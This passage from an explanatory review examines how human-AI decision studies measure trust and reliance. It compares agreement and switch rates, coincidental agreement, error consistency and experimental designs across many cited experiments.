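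Before the feedback screen, participants who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate followed it more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained 3.6 per cent of the variation between participants in the agreement rate and 6.1 per cent in the switch rate, but only 0.7 and 1.4 per cent after the feedback. The bonus made no detectable difference before or after the feedback. The trust ratings showed a similar pattern, which the researchers took as support for their behavioural measures.

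The effects were therefore small, though reliable in a sample of this size. They were clearer in the switch rate, as expected, because the agreement rate also includes all the dates on which a participant and the model agreed from the start.

In a second experiment with 757 people, the model was right about either 55 or 100 per cent of the first twenty dates, and participants were told its accuracy was either 60 or 90 per cent. The stated accuracy affected both rates before the feedback. Afterwards, it still had an effect on people who had seen the model get every date right, but no significant effect on those who had seen it get 55 per cent right.

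A third experiment, with 1,042 people, tested the effect of the model's observed performance. In the first half, the model was right 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers compared how often people followed the model only in the second half, when all groups saw the same predictions. People who had seen the model perform better followed it more, whether they had read that its accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent.

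Yin and her co-authors also found that, in their first experiment, agreement rates rose in every group after the feedback, even among people who had read that the model was 95 per cent accurate and then learned that it had got only 80 per cent right. If participants had been comparing the model's performance with its stated accuracy, this group should have followed it less. The data fit better with people comparing the model's performance with their own, as only 3.4 per cent of participants had done at least as well as the model. There was one exception in the second experiment. When a model with a stated accuracy of 90 per cent got only 55 per cent right, people who had done even worse did not follow it significantly more than before.

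The paper calls both rates "trust" throughout. It acknowledges that trust is hard to isolate, and that surprise or confusion about the gap between stated and observed accuracy may have affected the results.

A few months earlier, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had measured trust by agreement alone, defining it as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and each group of eighty saw the reviews with a different kind of help. Because the design was concurrent, participants gave no initial answer to compare with their final one, so Lai and Tan could only count matches. Someone guessing at random would match half of the predictions.

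Without help, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the model was right 87 per cent of the time. When participants saw the model's prediction along with the review's ten most important words, shaded by their weight in the model, they agreed with the model 78.7 per cent of the time. When random words were highlighted instead, agreement was 73.4 per cent, still significantly higher than with no highlighting, so people followed the model more even when the explanation was meaningless.

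This comparison is sound even without initial answers, because all groups judged the same set of reviews with the same predictions. The difference of 5.3 percentage points between the two kinds of highlighting is therefore easier to interpret than the 78.7 per cent figure, which includes answers that matched the AI's by coincidence.

Zhang and her co-authors saw another problem in Lai and Tan's task. The model was so much better than the participants that anything that made people follow it more would also make them more accurate, even if they followed its mistakes just as readily. Zhang's team therefore chose a task on which people and the AI were closer in accuracy. In their first experiment, 72 people predicted incomes from the same census data that Tsuchiya and Baba later used. The participants' own predictions were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI's 75 per cent.

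After making a prediction, each participant chose between it and the AI's. Some saw the AI's prediction before choosing, while others did not. Some also saw how confident the AI was. Zhang and her co-authors reported both the agreement rate and the switch rate as measures of trust, but considered the switch rate stricter because switching required a deliberate choice. When a participant's prediction matched a visible AI prediction, the software accepted it automatically, so the person made no decision to trust the AI.

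The researchers calculated the switch rate differently in the two conditions. When participants could see the AI's prediction, the researchers divided the number of switches by the number of disagreements. When the prediction was hidden, participants could not know whether they disagreed with it, so the researchers divided the number of times participants handed over the decision by the total number of trials. The two rates did not differ significantly, but they measure slightly different things. People are probably more willing to hand over difficult cases, and they are also more likely to disagree with the AI on those cases.

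The choice of measure affected one of their conclusions. In a further analysis, they compared people who saw the AI's confidence, people who saw an explanation of its prediction and people who saw neither. The switch rate differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.028) and was highest among those who saw the AI's confidence, but the agreement rate did not differ significantly (p = 0.537). With only nine people in each group, the agreement rate may have been too insensitive to detect the effect.

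### From "trust" to "reliance"

Later studies kept the formulas but often changed the name. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both rates to measure reliance and assessed trust separately with a questionnaire. Its 249 participants answered logic questions with four options and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. The paper describes the two rates as common in the literature, but notes that cases without an initial disagreement do not clearly indicate reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba also call the rates reliance, and *Adjust for Trust* uses the same term for the switch rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advertisements for used cars, calls a match between the participant's verdict and the AI's advice "adherence". A separate question asks about the AI's influence on a scale from 1 to 5.

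Someone who searches only for "reliance" will therefore miss several early studies. The word "trust" in a title may refer to ratings of trust, to agreement with the AI's answers, or to both.

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies published since 2018. From 729 results, they selected 22 that used behavioural data to measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Most of the 22 appeared between 2023 and 2025.

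| Measure or design | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Sequential design | 20 |
| Concurrent design | 4 |

The design counts add up to more than 22 because some papers used both designs. The switch-rate count comes from the review's main text, but its appendix lists only seven such studies.

These figures understate how often research on AI assistance uses agreement and switching as measures. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured reliance only through agreement, switching or accuracy, because none of these shows whether people were right to follow the AI. This rule would leave out studies like Lai and Tan's experiment. The eight studies that report agreement rates also used a more demanding measure.

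The selection probably also inflates the share of sequential designs. Several measures of appropriate reliance require an initial answer, which sequential designs record. Researchers who only want an agreement rate do not need one, so they can choose a concurrent design more freely.

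## Does agreement with the AI show trust in it?

Trust is an attitude and following advice is an act, and either can occur without the other. Researchers who treat agreement as a sign of trust assume that people follow an AI because they trust it.

Someone with little trust in an AI may still follow it because they are short of time, have nobody else to ask, or want something to blame if the answer is wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Conversely, someone may trust an AI but overrule it because they know the answer. A doctor who has read a patient's biopsy result has no reason to defer to a model that estimates the risk of cancer from symptoms, however good the model is.

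Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more, because these people knew the subject and had taught it before, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected the AI to make mistakes but used it far more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student who called the AI terrible at mathematics added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

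Eight interviews cannot show how common this is. The students were also describing whom they ask for help, not whether they accept a particular answer. In a judge-advisor experiment, judges usually receive advice without asking for it, so embarrassment and office hours hardly matter. Saving effort still matters, especially for crowdworkers who earn a fixed sum however long they think.

### A comparison of trust with self-confidence

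Suppose that a judge cares only about being right. The judge has answered a yes-or-no question and then learns that the AI disagrees, so exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be how likely the judge thought their own answer was to be correct before seeing the advice, and *a* how often they believe the AI is correct on questions like this one. If the judge assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to their own, the two possibilities have these probabilities before they compare answers:

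AI right and judge wrong = a × (1 − c)

judge right and AI wrong = c × (1 − a)

The AI is more likely than the judge to be right when a(1 − c) > c(1 − a), which simplifies to a > c. The judge should therefore switch to the AI's answer when their trust in the AI's accuracy exceeds their confidence in their own answer.

For example, an economist and a student might each judge whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The economist is 90 per cent sure and believes that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the product for the AI being right and the economist wrong is 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1), and the product for the reverse is 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9). The AI therefore has a 31 per cent chance of being right (0.08 ÷ 0.26), and the economist keeps the answer. The student is only 55 per cent sure and believes that the AI is right 60 per cent of the time. The same products are now 0.27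 and 0.22, so the AI has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and the student switches.

The student follows the AI and the economist does not, although the economist trusts it more. If all their questions were like this one, the student would have a switch rate of 100 per cent and the economist a rate of zero. A researcher who used the switch rate to measure trust would wrongly conclude that the student trusts the AI more.

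Under this rule, trust and agreement can also each change without the other. If the economist's trust rises from 80 to 89 per cent, the economist still keeps all of their own answers. If the student gets an easier question and is 65 per cent sure, the student stops following the AI without trusting it any less. Someone who has no idea of the answer will follow any AI that they think does better than a coin toss, so their agreement is almost no evidence of how much they trust it.

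A single switch therefore shows only that trust exceeded self-confidence on that question. Researchers can learn more by asking judges how likely their initial answer is to be correct. A judge who switches when 60 or 70 per cent sure, but not when 80 or 90 per cent sure, is acting as if the AI were right between 70 and 80 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes that the judge wants only to be right. A judge who also wants to finish quickly will switch at higher levels of confidence and seem to trust the AI more than they do.

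The idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence comes from research on industrial automation by John Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or operate by hand. The operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each operator's bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. The model also fit their behaviour when Lee introduced different faults. These percentages probably overstate the influence of trust and self-confidence, because models of this type also predict from a person's earlier behaviour, and people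 tend to stick with a setting.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same pattern in more recent simulations. People managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could choose to use an automated aid. They used it more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Self-confidence here means how good people think they are, which may differ from their actual ability. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between people's accuracy without automation and their use of it, and notes that people often overestimate their ability on difficult tasks.

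In all these experiments, people decided whether to use a machine rather than whether to accept a particular answer. But the comparison also fits the speed-dating experiments by Yin and her co-authors, where agreement with the model rose after nearly all participants learned that it had done better than they had.

### When measures of trust disagree

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, measured trust in four ways in the same experiment. Their 1,224 American crowdworkers predicted the outcomes of forty speed dates. For each date, they gave an initial answer, saw a model's prediction and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then rated how likely the model's prediction was to be correct, from 0 to 1. From these responses, Rechkemmer and Yin calculated each person's average belief in the model's predictions, agreement rate and switch rate. At the end, participants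 rated how much they had trusted the model in each half of the experiment, from 1 to 10.

The models differed in three ways. Their displayed confidence was either low (between 0.5 and 0.8) or high (between 0.8 and 1). Participants read that the model had been 60 or 90 per cent accurate on earlier data, and after twenty dates they learned that it had predicted 55 or 95 per cent of them correctly. In the second half, all participants saw the same yes-or-no predictions. The table gives the effects in that half as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

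| Measure | High rather than low displayed confidence | Stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 per cent | Observed accuracy of 95 rather than 55 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model's predictions were correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement rate | No detectable effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch rate | No detectable effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating | No detectable effect | 0.10 (not reliably above zero) | 0.77 |

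Displayed confidence had the largest effect on belief but no detectable effect on what people did. The result was similar in the first half. Among participants whose model was right about 55 per cent of those dates, high confidence raised belief by 7.2 percentage points (*d* = 0.72). The effects on the agreement rate (0.12) and the switch rate (0.15) were much smaller, and neither was reliably above zero.

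Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow a model only when their belief in its prediction passes a threshold. On a yes-or-no question, that threshold should be 50 per cent for someone who wants to be right. A seven-point rise from 45 to 52 per cent would then lead a person to follow the model, but the same rise from 65 to 72 would not change their answer, because they would already be following it. If this explanation is correct, displayed confidence did make people trust the predictions more, but agreement was too coarse a measure to show it.

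They also offer an explanation that casts doubt on the belief measure. Participants saw the model's confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and then gave their own belief on the same scale, so the displayed number may have pulled their answers towards it. If so, the change in belief was partly an artefact, and the agreement measure correctly showed no effect. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the trust ratings favour the second, because displayed confidence did not affect them either.

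Belief and the trust rating were both self-reported, yet in the second half the effects on the trust rating were more like those on the switch rate, which measured behaviour, than those on belief. Before asking whether behaviour matches trust, researchers therefore need to decide whether "trust" means belief in a particular answer or a general attitude to the system.

### How closely trust ratings match behaviour

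Patton collected 25 correlations from ten publications that compared people's trust ratings with their use of automation or their agreement with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

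The comparison with self-confidence helps explain why the average is so low. A sample of economists and students like the two above can produce a correlation near zero, or even a negative one, even though each person acts on their trust. Three of the correlations in Patton's list, all between −0.17 and −0.23, come from an earlier paper by Lee and Moray with 18 participants. These correlations used trust alone, whereas Lee's model added self-confidence and followed each operator over time.

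Trust and behaviour can change together when the machine changes, even if the correlation between them across people is low. Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that trust ratings and use both rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast.

The evidence has limits. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from only six people, and one publication supplied more than half of the observations. Much of the research concerns alarms and control systems rather than AI that answers questions. Studies of newer AI advice find somewhat stronger links, but each study has its own problems.

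In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight factual claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw an explanation. Participants then chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research. Their trust, measured by a questionnaire at the end, correlated at 0.425 with how often they had used the verdict. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study, so the two are not independent evidence.

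A correlation of 0.425 would account for 18 per cent of the variation between participants. However, Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35) within each of the three groups, which had seen different explanations or none. This can happen if the groups differ greatly. If one group both trusts the AI more and uses it more than another, the correlation across all participants may be positive even if the more trusting people within each group use it less.

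Differences between the groups cannot explain the overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement, because the groups were too similar. They used the AI's prediction 52, 58 and 54 per cent of the time, and the type of explanation accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation between participants. With such similar groups and a negative correlation within each, the overall correlation could be at most about 0.13. Even if the signs were reversed by mistake, positive correlations of the same size would give at most 0.37. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or they come from scores calculated in different ways. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so its 0.425 is weak evidence that trust and agreement are correlated.

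Even if the figure is right, it measures participants' willingness to act on the AI's verdict without further work, which is closer to trust than giving the same answer as the AI is. It does not measure agreement in the usual sense, because a participant who chose to do more research may have thought the AI was probably correct but wanted to check.

After their second decision, the 407 participants in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues rated their trust in the assistant's competence and their emotional trust, meaning how comfortable they felt relying on it. Only trust in competence predicted whether they followed the assistant's arguments against the experts (standardised coefficient 0.209, *p* = 0.040). This fits the idea that people follow an advisor they expect to be right. But the evidence is weak, because the result is only just significant and the two kinds of trust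 correlated at nearly 0.8, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have used the advice strategically or overrated their ability to judge it, but did not test either explanation. A researcher who measured only decisions would have concluded that this group trusted the assistant more.

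Because the trust questionnaire came after the decision, Yazan and colleagues don't treat trust as the cause. Someone who has just sided with an AI may rate it more highly to justify the choice. Agreement can also produce trust directly. Rechkemmer and Yin note that people whose predictions often match a model's may conclude that the model is accurate, especially if they aren't told how well it performs. *Adjust for Trust* avoids part of this problem by asking for a trust rating after each decision and testing whether it predicts a switch on the next one. According to the paper, earlier studies had found that a person's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance.

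How often people check an AI's answers may be a better sign of trust than how often they agree with them. Lee found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people with less trust more often based their decisions on the documents behind the verdict (a correlation of −0.29). Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people watched the automation, but this comes from only two studies with 41 participants in total.

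### Is behaviour the better evidence?

Miller (2022) argues in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that questionnaires measure only perceived trust, and that people demonstrate trust when they rely on a machine and accept the risk that it may be wrong. Miller cites an experiment in which people's trust ratings did not match their actions, and considers reliance the better measure of whether people trust a system as much as it deserves.

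This argument supports measuring behaviour, but not counting matching answers. Miller wants participants to have something to lose, and to choose whether to rely on the machine before they see its answer. Many agreement studies meet neither condition. Rechkemmer and Yin paid a one-dollar bonus if the participant was right about one date chosen at random from the forty, so a correct answer was worth two and a half cents on average, and Yazan and colleagues' participants had nothing at stake.

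Hiding the AI's answer rules out agreement by coincidence, since participants cannot accept a prediction just because it matches their own. But if the alternative is to do the task themselves, their choice still depends on their self-confidence. Zhang and her co-authors included such a condition in their income experiment, where a participant who handed over a prediction may have trusted the AI or simply felt unsure. Miller also describes a design in which participants get to know two AIs of different quality and then choose which one will do each task. They cannot choose to do it themselves, so their self-confidence no longer affects the result. Their choices show which AI they trust more, but not how much they trust either, because someone who distrusts both still has to pick one.

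Patton disagrees, arguing that measuring trust cannot replace measuring behaviour, or the reverse, and gives a practical reason to measure both. Two people may use the same machine equally often, one because they are confident in it and the other because their workload leaves no choice. The second person is likely to find the work more stressful and to take time from other tasks to watch the machine. Raees and Papangelis also want trust and behaviour measured separately.

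The case for measuring trust and reliance separately is stronger. Miller is right that a trust rating may not predict what people do, but that does not make their actions a measure of trust. Miller too would ideally collect questionnaires and interviews alongside data on reliance. An agreement rate alone is weak evidence of how much people trust an AI. A difference in agreement between randomly assigned groups can be better evidence, provided that the groups answer the same questions, see the same advice, and differ only in what they have learned about the AI. Their self-confidence should then be equal on average, so the group that agrees with the AI more often probably trusts it more.

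Yin and her co-authors met these conditions by varying only the model's stated accuracy. A study that gives one group explanations may not meet them, because an explanation can also teach people about the question. If it makes people surer of their own answers, they may follow the AI less while trusting it as much or more.

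## How much agreement would there be if nobody relied on the AI?

A judge who ignores the AI will still give many of the same answers, because there is usually only one correct answer and both often find it. An agreement rate of 85 per cent could therefore reflect a lot of reliance or hardly any. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how often the judge's answers would have matched the AI's without any reliance.

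### Coincidental agreement on yes-or-no questions

Let *p* be the judge's unaided accuracy and *q* the AI's accuracy, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that the judge is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. Both are right with probability pq and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer, so the two match in both cases:

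coincidental agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the judge is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, 100 questions divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Judge wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They match on 62 questions (56 + 6) with no reliance. Suppose the judge then sees the AI's answers, and their final answers match on 85. If the judge kept the 62 answers that already matched, the other 23 matches came from the 38 disagreements, so the judge adopted the AI's answer in 61 per cent of those cases.

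Coincidental agreement rises with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares people with computer vision models, calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on 90.5 per cent of questions, while two who are each right 71.9 per cent of the time agree on 60 per cent. The paper concludes that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

Coincidental agreement can mislead a researcher who compares groups. In the example above, training that raised the judge's unaided accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent would raise coincidental agreement from 62 to 74 per cent. Trained judges who ignored the AI would therefore seem to rely on it more than untrained judges who also ignored it.

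Coincidental agreement is also high when one answer is much more common than the other. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from an AI that flagged the findings it predicted were present. Final answers matched the AI's on 91 per cent of findings in one group and 89 per cent in another. But the AI flagged only 11 per cent of findings, and every answer on the form started as "no". A radiologist who submitted the form untouched would have matched the AI on 89 per cent of findings.

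### Shared errors and extra options

People and AIs often struggle with the same questions, and then they match more often than the formula predicts. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the judge gets 90 per cent of them right and the AI gets them all right. The other half are hard, and the judge gets 50 per cent right and the AI 60 per cent. Their overall accuracies are still 70 and 80 per cent. But they match on 90 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones, so they match on 70 per cent overall instead of the 62 per cent the formula predicts.

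On yes-or-no questions, the match rate is the independent rate plus twice the covariance between the judge's correctness and the AI's, each scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The covariance here is 0.04, which accounts for the extra 8 points. If the AI tended to be wrong on the questions people get right, the covariance would be negative and the match rate would be below the independent rate.

Researchers who compare people with vision models express the same idea as error consistency, the measure examined in *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

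error consistency = (observed match rate − independent match rate) ÷ (1 − independent match rate)

It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two are always right and wrong together. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in the models' training data, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. Nobody knows whether judges and AIs in advice experiments fall in the same range, but these values would change the example considerably:

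| Error consistency | Matches without reliance, out of 100 | Disagreements | Switch rate implied by a final agreement of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| 0.15 | 68 | 32 | 54% |
| 0.45 | 79 | 21 | 28% |

The same agreement rate could thus come from a judge who usually defers in a disagreement or from one who usually doesn't.

*Beyond AI advice* gives evidence that people tend to make mistakes on the same questions as the AI in advice tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The paper simulates a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree, and neither person has seen the AI's answer. In these disagreements, the second person was correct 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but only 47 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong.

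With more than two options, two wrong answers need not match. If there are *k* options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect ones, the second part of the formula shrinks:

coincidental agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ (k − 1)

For the judge and AI in the example, this gives 58 per cent agreement with four options and 56.4 per cent with sixteen. Extra options reduce agreement only slightly because most of it comes from both being right. Wrong answers are also seldom spread evenly. If everyone who errs picks the same tempting option, agreement goes back up to 62 per cent.

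All these calculations need an estimate of how the judge would have answered alone, and each way of estimating this requires its own assumptions.

### Counting only initial disagreements

The simplest remedy is the switch rate, which leaves out every question on which the judge and the AI agreed from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance in the same way and states two assumptions behind this definition. The person must be able to make their own prediction about each question, and must look at the AI's recommendation before deciding. According to the paper, reliance is hard to conceive of without them.

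The measure also requires that the judge's initial answer be the one they would have given if nobody had offered advice, and that they would have kept it without the AI's advice. It misses any reliance when the initial answer already matches the AI's, as when a judge was about to change a correct answer until the AI confirmed it.

Disagreements are also unrepresentative of the full set of questions. The judge in the example is right on 70 per cent of all questions but on only 14 of the 38 disagreements, or 37 per cent. The switch rate of 61 per cent comes from these mostly difficult questions, so it would probably overestimate switching on questions the judge usually gets right.

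### Comparing with people who get no advice

A group without advice provides the baseline directly, so there is no need to assume that errors are independent. If the unaided group matches the AI's answers on 62 per cent of questions and the group with advice on 85 per cent, the advice has again removed 23 of every 38 disagreements, or 61 per cent.

Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, which contain over 41,000 human decisions, unaided people disagreed with the AI in about 33 per cent of cases. The paper's separate figures for correct and incorrect advice imply that people adopted the AI's answer in roughly 29 per cent of those disagreements. That would raise agreement from about 67 to about 76 per cent, so nearly nine-tenths of the final agreement would have existed without any advice.

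The two groups must be alike and answer the same questions, which random assignment ensures in a large enough sample. The comparison also measures only the net change. If advice moved 30 answers towards the AI and 7 away from it, the difference would be 23, the same as if it had moved 23 towards the AI and none away. The estimate for a single question can be very noisy. In the hotel-review data from Lai and Tan, only five unaided people judged each review, so one person's answer changes the baseline by 20 percentage points. When the group with advice agreed with the AI less often than the unaided group did, *Beyond AI advice* recorded the difference as zero. This removes negative errors but keeps positive ones, which raises the average.

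Researchers need fewer participants if they use the same people as their own baseline, hiding the advice on some questions chosen at random. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, participants saw the AI's prediction only if they asked for it, which they did on 26.5 per cent of trials. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its prediction than when the software displayed it automatically. People who ask for help may be less sure of their answer or more willing to accept one, so the trials on which they did not ask are a poor guide to how they would have answered the rest without the AI.

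Even hiding advice at random has a drawback, since advice on one question may affect the answer to the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a courtroom judge saw a computer-generated risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is available for only half of them.

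In one of Raji and Liu's models, the decision-maker starts to follow the AI once the share of past cases with advice exceeds a threshold. If that threshold were 60 per cent, the Wisconsin experiment would find no influence, even though the judge would follow the score in every disagreement if the court displayed it in all cases. The model is hypothetical, and the original researchers found no sign that one case affected another, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

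The unaided answers can also change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the difference between people who lose the AI's help after using it and people who never had it. If participants learn from the AI, their answers on trials without advice will become more like the AI's, and the baseline will be too high. If they get out of practice, it may be too low.

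Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose a design in which some participants always receive advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop receiving it at randomly chosen times. This lets researchers separate the effect of seeing advice for the first time from the effect of getting used to it, but the estimates are less precise for the same number of participants.

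### Estimating the missing answers with a model

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) object that asking for an initial answer is somewhat artificial, because AI assistants are meant to reduce people's workload. They used a concurrent design instead. In their study, 132 crowdworkers sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and truck. Participants saw the AI's suggestions on 48 images in a row, then worked through 16 without help, and completed this cycle four times. Depending on the group, the AI was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and learned the correct one afterwards.

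The images without help show how able each participant is and how difficult each image is. From these, a statistical model can estimate *θ*, the probability that a particular person would have classified a particular image correctly alone. The model then assumes that people keep an answer that matches the AI's and otherwise switch with probability *α*. When the AI is right, the chance that the final answer matches is:

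θ + (1 − θ) × α

The first term is coincidental agreement and the second is reliance. When the AI is wrong, θ is replaced in both terms by the chance that the person would make the same mistake alone. With only two options, that chance is 1 − θ. If θ is 0.7 and α is 0.61, the match rate is 88 per cent when the AI is right and 73 per cent when it is wrong. For an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the average is 85 per cent, as in the earlier example. The model does this calculation in reverse, using the observed matches to estimate the α that best explains them.

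A later test of such a model compared 60 people who used a concurrent design with 75 who did the same task in a sequential design. The model estimated the first group's switch rates without using any initial answers from trials with advice. Its estimates followed the same patterns as the switches researchers observed in the second group, although the exact rates differed somewhat. In both groups, people adopted the AI's answer more often when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and when they were assigned a more accurate AI.

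The test supports the method for this kind of task, in which hundreds of answers per person and repeated judgments of every image make the estimates feasible. The model includes the difficulty of each image, so it allows for images that are hard for both people and the AI. But some of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that a person's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 15 categories, whereas someone who fails to recognise a distorted cat is more likely to answer "dog" than "truck". If the AI also tends to answer "dog", the model will count some shared errors as reliance. It also assumes that a person's switch rates stay fixed throughout the experiment, even though participants received feedback that could change them.

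### Does asking for an initial answer change reliance?

Switch rates are easier to obtain than any of these estimates, but they come from people who have already committed to an answer. This commitment may make them defend the answer, or it may give them something to check the advice against. Experiments comparing the two designs have produced conflicting results.

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, eleven radiologists saw the AI's flags together with the X-ray, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing the flags. Agreement with the AI was 91 per cent in the concurrent group and 89 per cent in the sequential group (p = 0.04). For findings that the AI flagged, where a blank answer could not count as agreement, the concurrent and sequential groups marked the finding as present in 71 and 65 per cent of cases respectively (p = 0.07).

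The researchers also used the fact that the AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60 per cent. Findings just below and just above that threshold should be much alike apart from the flag. At the threshold, the probability that a radiologist marked the finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and 11 in the sequential group. The flags therefore seem to have had more influence on radiologists who saw them from the start.

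Radiologists in the sequential group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Of these changes, 65 were on findings where they had disagreed with the AI, about 5 per cent of all such disagreements. The changes raised their agreement rate by at most about 0.6 of a percentage point, so nearly all of the 89 per cent agreement existed before they saw any advice. A researcher with only this group's switch rate would conclude that the AI hardly mattered, but it mattered more in the other group. With 19 participants, the size of that difference is uncertain.

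Fogliato and colleagues also summarise three earlier comparisons with lay participants. Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often if they had answered first. Green and Chen found slightly better predictions overall when people answered first. Fogliato and two other colleagues detected no difference in a 2021 experiment.

Newer experiments have not settled the matter. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgment first were less likely to reproduce a misleading recommendation. Like Kornowicz and Thommes, Kokje and colleagues showed advice in their last face-matching experiment only when it contradicted the participant's initial answer. They conclude that delaying advice and showing it selectively makes people follow wrong advice less but also disregard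 correct advice more.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that people who gave an initial answer followed wrong advice more often than those who saw the advice from the start. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. The simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15, and people in a pre-study had been right 70 per cent of the time. If participants were as accurate as the pre-study group and their errors were independent of the AI's, those who ignored the AI would still have agreed with it on about 59 per cent of cases.

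Other studies found no clear difference. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 24.2 per cent of the 132 people who saw the AI's assessment first went along with at least one of its three errors, compared with 21.1 per cent of the 128 who judged first (p = 0.545). *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, measured diagnostic accuracy instead of agreement. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, not a significant difference. Reliance could still have differed, because following more of the AI's correct advice and more of its wrong advice can leave accuracy unchanged.

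The studies differ in their tasks, participants and ways of presenting advice, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. But a switch rate from a sequential design may underestimate or overestimate reliance on software that shows its advice immediately. Researchers can check this by running both designs alongside a group without advice. If the unaided group matches the AI on 62 per cent of questions, the sequential group on 80 per cent and the concurrent group on 85 per cent, the advice removed 47 per cent of disagreements in the sequential design and 61 per cent in the concurrent one.

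### Changes of mind without advice

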